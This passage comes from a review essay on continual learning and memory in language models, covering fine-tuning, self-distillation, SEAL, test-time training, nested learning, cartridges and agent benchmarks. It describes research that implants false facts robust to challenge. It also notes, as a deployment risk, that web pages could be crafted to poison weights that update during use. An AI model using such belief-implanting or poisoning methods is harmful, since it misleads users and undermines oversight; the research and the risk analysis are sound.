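However, the lost facts were not entirely gone. O'Neill and colleagues examined facts that the model had learned through repetition but could no longer answer any questions about. Training had made the model assign a higher likelihood to the original sentences, and typically 69% of that increase remained. Most of the wrong answers contained material from facts taught later. The newer facts seem to have interfered with the older ones without fully erasing them. Similarly, when information about someone is meant to be deleted, a model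 may still hold traces of it after it stops answering questions about them.

### How firmly an implanted fact holds

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested more demanding kinds of use. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on false facts, one at a time, such as the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. For each fact, another model wrote 40,000 documents consistent with it, including news articles and textbook passages. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a LoRA adapter on the mixture. Without the web pages and a tag marking the invented documents, the model tended to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

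The trained model applied the new temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and implanted facts affected its rough estimates of quantities several steps removed from them. It usually kept to the implanted fact when told that its training had included something false, and when another model argued with it for four turns. In a separate test with a smaller model, the researchers trained simple classifiers on its internal activity to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements. The classifiers caught most of the falsehoods but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

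Other ways of adding the facts were less successful. A persuasive prompt led the model to use a false fact, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights associated with a fact, did poorly on nearly every test. Fine-tuning was also unreliable for claims that contradict basic science. The model would use a false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identify the same law as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

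These results are encouraging for memory, because most facts about a user's life don't contradict anything the model has already learned. But 40,000 documents is a lot of training data for one fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a method that uses less data, in which a model learns from a few hundred documents per fact to accept claims in a marked part of its prompt. This works better than ordinary prompting, but the model abandons the claims under pressure more easily than one trained on 10,000 documents for a single fact. Holding on to a fact also isn't always desirable, because if a deadline moves again, the user will want the assistant to drop the old date immediately.

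Methods that edit selected weights still work after 10,000 edits made together but deteriorate badly when the edits come in sequence, according to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026). The paper presents a sequential method that produces exactly the same model as a single batch would. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) instead describes a method that teaches new facts through stories and questions that require reasoning. Over five rounds of updates, performance on earlier rounds declined only modestly.

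### Mixing old material with the new

The simplest protection is to keep training on old material, a method called replay. Marek and colleagues add a term for it to the training error:

L_total = L_new + λ L_replay

A larger λ protects the old material more strongly. Researchers taught a tiny model to add numbers, then reverse digits, sort digits and do a different kind of addition. With ordinary training, each new task wiped out the earlier ones. The model forgot nothing when it first generated examples of its earlier tasks and the researchers mixed these into the training.

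Developers can use replay without the original training data. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a text, and it produced passages resembling its training data. Penalising changes to its predictions on those passages almost eliminated forgetting while it learned Verilog, a language for designing computer hardware. Lin and colleagues object that replay takes more computation as a model gains experience, because there is more to rehearse.

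In the largest of these trials, Öncel and colleagues trained six models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on 6 or 40 billion tokens of web text collected after their original training. Each model's average over thirteen general tests stayed within one percentage point of where it started. Five of the six improved on questions about recent news, and five improved on questions about older news. The researchers think this is mainly because 60% to 70% of the web addresses in the new data had appeared in earlier collections, so the training included unplanned replay.

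Those averages hide a good deal of forgetting. On true-or-false questions about older events, OLMo2-7B changed 26% of its answers from wrong to right and 9% from right to wrong. Some of these changes must be guesses that happened to go the other way, but a user who relied on an answer that became wrong is still worse off. The gains were also modest, averaging 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1 for recent events. This kind of training can keep a model broadly up to date, but a developer can't rely on it to teach a particular fact.

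### Updating only a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues reduced interference by changing very few weights at a time. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced part of one of the 22 layers with a memory of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, as in attention, but these are weights that persist between sessions. For each token, the model reads 32 slots in each of four heads.

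Training every slot that the new material used still caused forgetting, because some slots do general work such as predicting grammar. The researchers therefore adapted TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find words distinctive of a document. In simplified notation, the score of slot i is

score(i) = uᵢ × log [(N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1)]

Here uᵢ is slot i's share of all lookups for the new material, N is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, and nᵢ is how many of those batches use the slot. With N = 1,000, a slot that receives 0.3% of the lookups and appears in 10 ordinary batches scores 0.003 × log(1,001 / 11), or about 0.014. A slot that receives 1% of the lookups but appears in every ordinary batch scores zero. Training changes only the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else. This brings the product of the two gradients in the interference formula closer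 to zero.

The model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, changing 500 slots at each step. The researchers then measured how far its score had fallen on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions:

| Method | Fall in NaturalQuestions score |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

Sparse memory fine-tuning learned at least as many of the new facts as full fine-tuning and LoRA did. Part of its advantage came from the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Lin and colleagues used the optimiser that suited each method best, which for sparse memory was a simpler one. With that simpler optimiser, full fine-tuning and LoRA forgot less but also learned less.

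Most existing models have no such memory, so later work has tried to add one. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) added one to a Qwen model with half a billion weights, which then learned new facts with little forgetting. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) found that the results depend heavily on how the memory is added. Replacing existing layers with memory lowered trivia scores by 5 to 8 points and raised medical scores by only about 1 point. Adding memory alongside the existing layers raised the medical score from 34.4% to 36.9% and lowered the trivia score by 0.4 points.

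The low forgetting therefore holds up when other researchers test the method, though a gain of 2.5 points isn't much learning. Lin and colleagues accept that document retrieval is already a natural solution for facts. They hope their method will eventually help models improve at skills such as programming, but they haven't tested this yet.

### Using the model as its own teacher

In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to copy an expert's answer word for word, even where it would have put the same point differently. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles instead. The teacher sees the question x and an expert's example c. The student sees only the question and writes its own answer. At each word of that answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, reducing

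D(π(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c))

where π is the model's probabilities and D measures how far apart the two sets are. This moves something from the context window into the weights, which makes it the closest of these methods to consolidation in people.

The method needs a teacher that performs well but remains similar to the student. On a test of using software tools, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time when shown the relevant example. The teacher's probabilities also stayed much closer to the original model's than those of a model fine-tuned on the examples. The next table shows the results after training on each of three skills. The score for old abilities is the average over six general tests, which was 65.5 for the original model.

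| New skill | Score before | Ordinary fine-tuning: new skill | Ordinary fine-tuning: old abilities | Self-distillation: new skill | Self-distillation: old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 53.4 | 70.2 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 70.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical reasoning | 30.1 | 35.5 | 60.2 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. The model knew nothing about these events beforehand. It answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly after self-distillation and 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%. Training on the articles alone gave 9% on direct questions and 7% on indirect ones. They report how well the model kept its old abilities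 after learning the three skills, but not after learning these facts.

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. On a model with 3 billion weights, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, because a small model learns too little from an example in its context to be a good teacher. On a model with 14 billion weights, it did seven points better. The student sometimes copied the teacher in beginning answers with "Based on the text...", even though the student had no text.

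*Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) repeated the chemistry experiment and found a much smaller advantage for self-distillation. Old abilities fell by 6.6 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.5 with self-distillation, compared with 12.1 and 1.0 in the original experiment. The paper's own method, which mixes the student's words with the teacher's, reduced the drop to 1.4 points. The newer Qwen3-4B showed little forgetting under any method.

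*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that self-distillation taught three models less than 11% of the material from recent news they knew almost nothing about. It preserved their old abilities only because they had barely learned. The paper's explanation is that a student with no relevant knowledge writes poor answers, which give the teacher little worth correcting. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why self-distillation worked for the disasters, where the model also started with no relevant knowledge. In O'Neill and colleagues' sequence of twenty facts, related methods in which the student wrote its own answers retained 27% to 31%, compared with 46% for direct training on varied examples.

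The method has some theoretical support. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) proves, in a simplified model of reasoning, that self-distillation can retain earlier tasks where ordinary fine-tuning overwrites them. But the proof assumes that consecutive tasks don't conflict, so it doesn't cover a fact that has changed, such as a moved deadline.

### Having the model write its own training data

O'Neill and colleagues had another model write their varied examples. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which the model writes its own training examples. The model reads a passage and lists its implications, and the researchers call this text a self-edit. They train a LoRA adapter on it, then ask the updated model questions about the passage without showing it again.

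A second, outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five self-edits. The researchers ran three trials of each one, training a copy of the model on it and then testing the copy. They kept the most useful of the five and trained the model to write more like it. Each round took 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 short training runs, or about six hours on two H100 chips, and the researchers did two rounds.

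| Training material | Correct answers about one passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% |
| Implications the model wrote before the outer loop | 39.7% |
| Implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| Implications the model wrote after the outer loop | 47.0% |

When the model learned 200 passages in a single run, it scored 43.8%. The comparison with GPT-4.1 is impressive for a model with 7 billion weights, but the updated model still missed more than half the questions on passages it can understand when they are in its prompt. SEAL also helped a smaller model choose how to train itself on visual puzzles, raising its success rate from 20% to 72.5%. That test had only eight puzzles, all chosen because the model could solve them with the right training.

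SEAL rewards a self-edit for teaching the model new material but doesn't reward it for preserving what the model already knows. When Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a series of passages, its scores on the earlier ones gradually declined. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) tested a longer series of 100 passages, after which SEAL retained 1.3%. The paper's method adds a reward for retention, which raised the figure to 20.5%. Zweiger and colleagues' model answered 32.7% of similar questions before any training, so a long series of updates may leave a model worse than no updates would.

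### Whether fine-tuning counts as storage

After fine-tuning on material m, a model answers a later question with probability

p(a | q; θ′)

where θ′, unlike a frozen model's weights, depends on m. The model's gain can therefore be above zero even under the strictest reading of Hendrycks and colleagues' rules, which excludes a notes file.

But storage also requires a system to acquire the information from experience, and in all these experiments people chose the material and started the training. Teachers choose material for their pupils too, so that choice alone is not disqualifying. But a pupil also remembers things the teacher never planned, such as who sat in the next seat, whereas a released model's weights don't change after a conversation unless someone trains the model on it. If the assessed system is the model alone, fine-tuning shows that its weights can hold new knowledge, but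 not that it can acquire knowledge from experience. SEAL comes closer because the model writes its own training data, but people still supplied the passages and the test questions.

The answer changes if the assessed system includes software that automatically collects each day's conversations, turns them into examples and trains the model on them overnight. Such a product would acquire information from experience, even if its weights stayed fixed during the day. It would still have to store that information stably. After twenty facts, O'Neill and colleagues' best method kept fewer than half of the earlier ones usable, and two days of experience would contain far more than twenty.

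A changed fact, such as a moved deadline, still belongs in a file. Fine-tuning is better suited to learning an editor's taste, because a year of corrections supplies the variety that these methods need. Greenblatt guessed that fairly simple fine-tuning would solve Patel's editing problem. The closest support is an experiment in which Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model three skills in turn, and it kept the earlier ones. However, the model had expert answers to imitate, and learning from an editor's corrections to a few hundred transcripts would be a harder test.

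## Model designs that keep learning after training

Fine-tuning can add new material to a model's weights, but someone has to gather the material and start the training. Several newer designs let the model learn while it runs by updating some of its internal values as it reads. Whether this amounts to memory depends on what those values retain and how long the software keeps them.

### Training on the text as it arrives

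In test-time training, a model trains on a document while reading it, which compresses the document into some of the model's weights. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) compare this to attending a first lecture on machine learning. Years later, a person may not recall the lecturer's first word but still benefits from the intuition they gained.

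Their model reads 1,000 tokens at a time. It predicts each token from the earlier ones, then uses its errors to adjust the weights. With W for the weights that change and ℓᵢ for the average error on batch i, each step is

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η ∇ℓᵢ(Wᵢ₋₁)

A document of 128,000 tokens therefore produces 128 training steps. This inner loop is the same calculation as ordinary training.

Ordinary training looks for weights that already predict well, and these may not improve much from a few steps on a new document. The researchers therefore add an outer loop, which runs before release and chooses the starting weights, W₀. It runs the inner loop on each training text and reduces the average error along the way:

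L(W₀) = [ℓ₁(W₀) + ℓ₂(W₁) + … + ℓₙ(Wₙ₋₁)] / n

Each batch counts towards this error before the model trains on it, so the outer loop rewards learning that helps predict later text. Because all later weights depend on W₀, the outer loop must compute how changing W₀ would alter every subsequent training step. In a small demonstration, the researchers removed all attention from a network. The inner loop alone barely helped, but with both loops the network predicted text almost as well as one with full attention.

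Tandon and colleagues call the method end-to-end because both loops reduce the error in predicting the next token. Earlier designs, such as the one in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024), gave individual layers a separate learning task.

The full model uses ordinary attention for the latest 8,000 tokens and relies on its changed weights for anything older. Training steps change only feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network. Feed-forward layers process each token separately and hold much of a model's knowledge. Each layer that changes is paired with a frozen one that protects what the model learned before release.

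The largest models in the study had 3 billion weights and were trained on 164 billion tokens. On books of up to 128,000 tokens, the new design predicted text slightly better than full attention. It also processed the longest texts 2.7 times as fast, because its computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

However, most of the lead over full attention comes from the early part of each text. It is already present in the first 1,000 tokens, before the model has taken a training step, so it isn't evidence of better memory. The researchers suggest that the lead arises because their starting weights need to suit only the next batch, while fixed weights must suit the whole document. The comparison with a model that has the same 8,000-token window but no learning is better evidence of memory. That model did worst of all the designs tested at 128,000 tokens, so the training steps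 clearly carried something useful forward.

### Where full attention still does better

What they carried forward did not include exact details. Tandon and colleagues hid a pass key in a long text and asked each model to find it. The window's share of the text, in the second column, predicts the results closely:

| Length of text (tokens) | Share of text inside the window | Found with test-time training | Found with the window alone | Found with full attention |
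|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 24% | 26% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 13% | 13% | 13% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6% | 6% | 7% | 99% |

The learning model apparently found the key only while it was still in the window. After that, the changed weights did not help.

The test is hard for a method that compresses, because the key is unrelated to the surrounding text and wouldn't help predict the rest. But many things a user wants remembered are like this. A new deadline or a phone number can matter a great deal to the user but barely help predict the next page. Test-time training seems better suited to absorbing an author's style or the general subject of a book, with attention or a notes file used for the details.

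### Parts that learn at different speeds

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) observes that a standard model has only two update speeds. Attention takes account of every new token but loses everything when the context ends, while the feed-forward layers never change after training. The paper adds speeds in between, using a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different intervals. If one block updates every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000, a text of 100,000 tokens changes the first block 100 times and the second 10 times. The fast block adapts and forgets quickly, but the slow one may still hold something the fast one has lost, so the model can partly recover it.

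The researchers call their model Hope. One version also learns to change itself by generating the training targets for its own memory layers. Another keeps standard attention and adds only the chain of blocks. The researchers converted existing versions of Llama 3 with 3 billion and 8 billion weights to this second kind, using 15 billion tokens of extra training.

In the most relevant test, a converted model learned to translate two languages absent from its earlier training, first Manchu and then Kalamang, from material it read during use. An ordinary model that learned both in its context window fell back nearly to its original performance. Hope with three additional update speeds did almost as well as the ordinary model did when it learned each language separately. Results improved with each added speed, which is good evidence that the different speeds reduce interference.

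Exact recall is again weaker without attention. In another experiment, the researchers trained models from scratch on about 50 billion tokens and tested them on texts of 16,000:

| Item to find | Standard model | Hope without full attention | Hope with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass key | 79.8% | 100% | 100% |
| A long random identifier | 40.8% | 24.8% | 42.4% |
| The right one of several labelled items | 61.4% | 14.8% | 60.8% |

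Hope beat the standard model on the easiest task but did much worse when it had to tell similar items apart. Adding full attention removed that weakness but also eliminated the memory savings.

Hope also answered questions about texts of up to 10 million tokens, far longer than the context windows of leading models. It was first fine-tuned on the same kind of question, and the researchers acknowledge that small models, including Hope, can do far worse without this step. In Google's more optimistic announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) say the approach aims to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. The experiments support the claim of mitigation, but not of complete avoidance, and they used models much smaller than the leading ones.

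### Sleep and dreaming

Even a slow block must eventually update, and it can then overwrite older knowledge. *Language Models Need Sleep* addresses this with a phase in which the model takes in no new material and reorganises what it has already learned. Behrouz and colleagues divide this phase into consolidation and dreaming.

Consolidation happens just before a fast block is due to change. The software computes the change but, before applying it, adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block. It trains only those weights, so that the model with the changed fast block behaves like the model before the change. Leaving the slower block's older weights frozen protects what they hold. The software then applies the change and clears temporary weights from the fast block to make room for new learning.

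The model therefore needs more active weights after each sleep. The researchers suggest building the spare weights in from the start and switching them on when needed. This makes the design practical, but a model that kept learning for years would use up a fixed reserve unless it also had a way to select what to discard.

In the dreaming phase, the model uses an extended version of SEAL to write its own practice material, or "dreams". As it writes, the software brings in randomly chosen parts of the network, which is meant to connect new knowledge with unrelated old knowledge. The software keeps the dreams that seem likely to change the weights most, plus a few random ones, and rewards the model for dreams that improve its performance after it trains on them.

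Behrouz and colleagues repeated SEAL's test, in which a model answers questions about passages it has trained on but can no longer see:

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without self-written material | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep method, four speeds | 48.9% | 46.2% |

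Most of the gain comes from dreaming. Removing it lowers the score by 13 points with one passage and by 10 with 200. Consolidation without dreaming scores only 2 to 4 points higher than fine-tuning. The lead over SEAL is also small. The 200-passage test has 974 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points from chance alone, and a 3-point lead could easily be smaller in a repeat. Even at the best score, the model answers more than half the questions wrong.

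The paper also reports better mathematical reasoning. On one set of competition problems, an 8-billion-weight Qwen model improved from 73.8% to 79.2%, compared with 76.4% after a standard form of reinforcement learning. These problems test mathematical skill, though, and don't require the model to remember anything that happened to it.

A November 2026 paper by Jiajun Fan and others tried self-modification on a larger model, with 27 billion weights. According to Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, the researchers gave the model a broken version of itself to repair, and larger models were better at this. Downes thinks the paper may come to be seen as a turning point. The result suggests that a model can find which of its weights need changing, which is a large part of the problem. But the task was to restore an ability the model used to have, not to add new information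 such as Monday's news.

### A trained cache for one body of text

*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) trains a small key-value cache to stand in for a body of text, such as a patient's records or a company's accounts, without changing the model's weights. Loading this cartridge in place of the text makes the model respond much as if it had the whole text in its context window.

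A cartridge trained only to predict the text let the model reproduce it almost perfectly with 107 times less memory than the full cache, but the model did poorly on other kinds of questions. The researchers instead had the model question itself about short sections of the text, using prompts that asked for summaries, practical uses and creative responses as well as facts. They then trained the cartridge so that the model using it gave the same word probabilities as the model with the section in view. This is the teacher-and-student method of self-distillation, except that training changes the cache instead of the model's weights.

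Across three benchmarks, cartridges matched the quality of having the text in the context window while using 38.6 times less memory on average. The server could produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second when many users had different texts. A version of Llama 3 with a 128,000-token window could use a 484,000-token Kalamang textbook, because the training works on one section at a time. Two cartridges worked together without further training, so the model could answer questions that needed the annual reports of two companies.

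Keeping the new material out of the weights also protected the model's other abilities. When the researchers trained LoRA adapters on the same material, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as the adapters got bigger. With cartridges of up to nearly the same size, it fell only to 54.3%. Learning several things in turn may be harder. Behrouz and colleagues tried cartridges on their two-language test and found that the model forgot at least one of the languages, as it did with ordinary fine-tuning. Cartridges are a rival to their own design, so an independent repeat would be useful.

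### How long the learning lasts

People describe all of these designs as giving models memory, but what they learn lasts for very different lengths of time.

| Design | What changes | How long it lasted in the tests | Available in a new session? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | Some feed-forward weights | One document | No |
| Nested learning | Blocks of weights, at different speeds | One continuous stream of text | Untested in the translation task |
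| Sleep | New weights in slower blocks | After the passage had left the context | Yes, if the developer keeps the weights |
| Cartridges | A cache outside the weights | Until someone deletes the file | Yes, for that body of text |

Tandon and colleagues' model resets its weights to W₀ for each new document, so under Hendrycks and colleagues' rules its gain in a new session would be zero, like a frozen model's. A developer could save the changed weights instead. Tandon and colleagues point out that people don't reset their minds between problems, and they cite a robotics study in which a system that kept its learning improved much more than one that started afresh each time. But their outer loop prepared the starting weights only for texts of up to 128,000 tokens, so they have no evidence that the model would still work well after months of updates.

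The slower blocks in nested learning could in principle hold information for as long as the developer likes. In the translation test, the model learned both languages and answered the questions in one run, so the test shows resistance to interference but not retention over a long delay, and a delayed-recall test requires both.

The sleep method comes closest to storage in the strict sense, because the model answers from its weights without seeing the passage. But in the 200-passage test, the model was trained on all the passages in a single run, whereas a person's memory has to survive thousands of nights, each with new material. The closest equivalent would be to teach the model a few passages per sleep and keep asking it about the first ones.

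A cartridge lasts indefinitely but is fixed once trained. If a deadline in the source text changes, the developer has to retrain the cartridge or add the correction as ordinary text. The cartridge is also a file outside the model's weights, so an evaluator who bans external stores would have to exclude it along with written notes.

### Obstacles to deployment

If each user's model learns separately, the provider has to store separate weights for each user and load them for every request. Tandon and colleagues' method changes about 88 million of a model's 760 million weights, or 12%. If the same share changed in a model the size of Qwen3.6-27B, each user's changed weights would take up about 6.3 GB. The model's key-value cache takes up roughly that much space for 96,000 tokens, so for a user with a very long history, changed weights could take less memory than a long context.

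However, serving 100 users at once would require 630 GB of personal weights, enough to fill about eight H100 chips, on top of the 54 GB model that they could otherwise share. Cartridges avoid some of the difficulty of serving many users because existing servers already manage a separate cache for each user, while LoRA adapters need special software to run efficiently for many users.

Learning also takes extra compute. Eyuboglu and colleagues needed about 30 minutes on eight H100s, or four chip-hours, to train one good cartridge for a model with 8 billion weights. Doing that every night for a million users would take 4 million chip-hours, enough to keep about 167,000 chips running all day. The researchers describe their software as unoptimised and suggest training when demand is low, but a leading model is far larger than 8 billion weights. Test-time training needs its extra compute mainly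 before release. Its outer loop makes training 3.4 times slower than usual on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of the training. Tandon and colleagues hope to reduce the extra training time by starting from an existing model.

If everyone's conversations update the same weights, one person's private information could appear in another's answers. Giving each user separate weights prevents this and makes it easy to delete everything about a user at once. Deleting a single fact is much harder, as it is after fine-tuning, and consolidation adds to the difficulty by copying knowledge from one block to another. The safest method would be to restore a version from before the model learned the fact and repeat all the later training without it, so the provider would have to keep the old version and the user's past data.

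Safety testing is probably the most serious obstacle. If a million copies of a model each changed daily, tests run before release would cover only the version they started from. The LoRA result shows that learning one body of text can lower a model's score on an unrelated test by nine points, and it could weaken the model's safety training in the same way without anyone noticing.

Learning from use would also give outsiders a way to influence the weights. Any web page the model reads could become training data, including one written to change its behaviour. The resulting changes to the weights could affect every later conversation unless the software resets the model after each document.

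Developers could reduce these risks by freezing most of the weights, running a fixed set of safety tests after each update and going back to the previous version if the model fails. New weights can still change how the frozen ones affect the model's behavior. Repeated testing would add to the cost for every user, and automatic tests would catch only the problems their designers had thought of.

### Whether any released model learns this way

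As of early December 2026, no leading developer appears to have released a model whose weights change as an individual uses it. Google has published the most prominent research on the subject, but Google Research's announcement of 27 October 2026, *The sleep framework*, says that models "remain largely static" once deployed.

The "dreaming" features from Anthropic and OpenAI only rewrite notes, while the method in Google's sleep research trains the model. The similar vocabulary makes this difference easy to miss. PaperAgent's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI Are Adding ‘Dreaming’ to Their LLMs* presents the two approaches together, as though they were versions of the same thing.

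The released product closest to these designs is still Cursor's autocomplete, which Javed gives as an example. Its developer updates one shared model with data from large numbers of users.

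## Whether AI agents improve with experience

An AI agent whose weights are frozen can learn from its work only through its context window or an external store. Benchmarks such as LoCoMo test how well it can recall what those contain, but not whether it does its next task any better. An agent can accurately quote last week's correction and still repeat the mistake. The reverse happened with the amnesic patient H.M., who got better at tracing a star without remembering that he had practised.

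*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) directly measures whether agents improve with experience. It gives an agent a series of related tasks and compares its results with those of an identical agent that starts afresh on each task.

### Tasks with something to learn

In Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), the transcript of an August talk, project lead Parth Asawa explains why the simpler approach of giving an agent an existing benchmark's questions one after another doesn't work. Solving one problem in a mathematics competition hardly helps with the next, so even a perfect learner would gain little.

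Asawa and colleagues designed tasks that share a hidden regularity, which an agent can discover only by working on them. The agent has to start well below the maximum score, and its training must not contain the answer. The agent also needs feedback, such as a score or an error message. Two or three specialists in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help.

| Domain | Tasks | What an agent can learn |
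|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels exist, including those that are silent at the moment |
| Programming | 19 | Where things are in two software projects, and how to test changes |
| Disease research | 20 | Which traits predict survival, from five studies with different biases |
| Database questions | 40 | How an unfamiliar database is organised |
| Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of each opponent |
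| Sales forecasting | 12 | How fast sales of different kinds of furniture grow in three cities |

### A database that changes halfway

In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon's office products, electronics and musical instruments. The researchers made the layout confusing, as real databases often are. For example, the price column is called "prc" and lists prices in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for the other two categories.

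Before answering each question, the agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries. If it answers correctly, it earns

reward = 1 − (exploratory queries / 15)

and a wrong answer earns nothing. An agent that needs six queries to find the right table and column earns 0.6. If it remembers where they are, it might need only one query for a similar question later, and earn 0.93.

After question 20, the researchers change the database. They add a column of updated electronics prices but leave the old column in place, so an agent that relies on its earlier knowledge will run a query that works but returns an outdated price. They also rename one table and replace it with a new one, and split some review dates into separate year and month columns. Much of what the agent learned is still correct, so discarding all of it would be wasteful. According to Asawa, the researchers tell the agent that a migration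 has happened. The difficulty is working out which parts of its knowledge are out of date.

### Measuring the gain

A strong model could do well on all 40 questions without learning anything from them. To separate learning from ability, Asawa and colleagues run each system once with its experience kept and once with a reset after every task. The gain is the reward with experience minus the reward with resets. A hard question lowers the reward in both runs, so its difficulty largely cancels out.

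A system that already earns 0.9 without experience can gain at most 0.1, while one that earns 0.2 has much more room. The researchers therefore divide the gain by the room available:

normalized gain = (with experience − without) / (maximum − without)

Normalized gain is the share of the possible improvement that a system achieves with experience. A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a normalized gain of 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. On the database task, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.21 without experience and 0.55 with it, a normalized gain of 44%.

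A gain of 100% is not realistic. On the database task, an agent would have to answer every question correctly, including the first, without exploring at all. An agent that started at 0.21 and then needed two queries for every question would be doing extremely well, but its gain would be 83%. Nobody has published human scores, although Snorkel AI, a company that helped build the benchmark, is working on some. We therefore can't tell whether a gain of 25% is much worse than a person would achieve.

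### Results for twelve systems

The simplest systems keep the whole history in the context window. The "notepad" systems let the model keep its own notes, while Mem0 retrieves short facts and ACE builds a playbook of advice. Claude Code and Codex are programming agents that compact their context when it gets long.

| System | Model | Normalized gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
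| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.3 |
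| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.2 |

All twelve systems improved with experience on average, so agents with frozen weights can learn from their work. A more capable model doesn't necessarily learn more. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained much less than the smaller, cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Spending more didn't reliably help either, since ACE cost the most and had one of the lowest gains.

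These averages combine very different results. Asawa and colleagues publish each system's total reward and gain in every domain, from which we can calculate the normalized gains:

| Domain | Sonnet 4.6, full history | Claude Code | GPT-5.4, full history | GPT-5.4, Mem0 | GPT-5.4, ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasting | 71% | 65% | 57% | 42% | 13% |
| Radio monitoring | 24% | 35% | 38% | 20% | 0% |
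| Database questions | 25% | 44% | 24% | 36% | 7% |
| Programming | 23% | 6% | 7% | 27% | 18% |
| Disease research | 7% | −13% | −2% | −3% | 13% |
| Poker | 3% | 7% | −4% | −2% | 0% |

Sales forecasting accounts for nearly half of the leading system's average. Without it, Sonnet's gain falls from 25% to 16%. The sales task also lets agents keep data and code files from year to year, which makes it easy to build on earlier work. In poker and disease research, the same systems learned little or got worse.

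Taking notes on past experience can make an agent perform much worse. Over 120 hands of poker, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) when it started every hand afresh, but only 115 when it had a notepad. It won 340 when it kept its full history instead, so the harm came from how it wrote or used its notes rather than from the experience itself.

### Whether plain context beats memory tools

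Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history in context works better than dedicated memory systems. The top of the ranking supports this, but systems are best compared when they use the same model. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained 20.2% and plain context gained 20.1%, at almost the same cost. The error ranges are wide enough that either could be better. With the same model, the notepad and ACE did much worse, so the paper has good evidence against those two tools but not against memory tools in general.

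Plain context looks better on total reward. Measured against a shared baseline, it scored 20.1% and Mem0 scored 15.1%, though these error ranges also overlap. The online leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, lists different gains for the same systems, with Mem0 at 22.4%, plain context at 18.9%, and the GPT-5.4 notepad at 15.6%, twice the figure in the paper.

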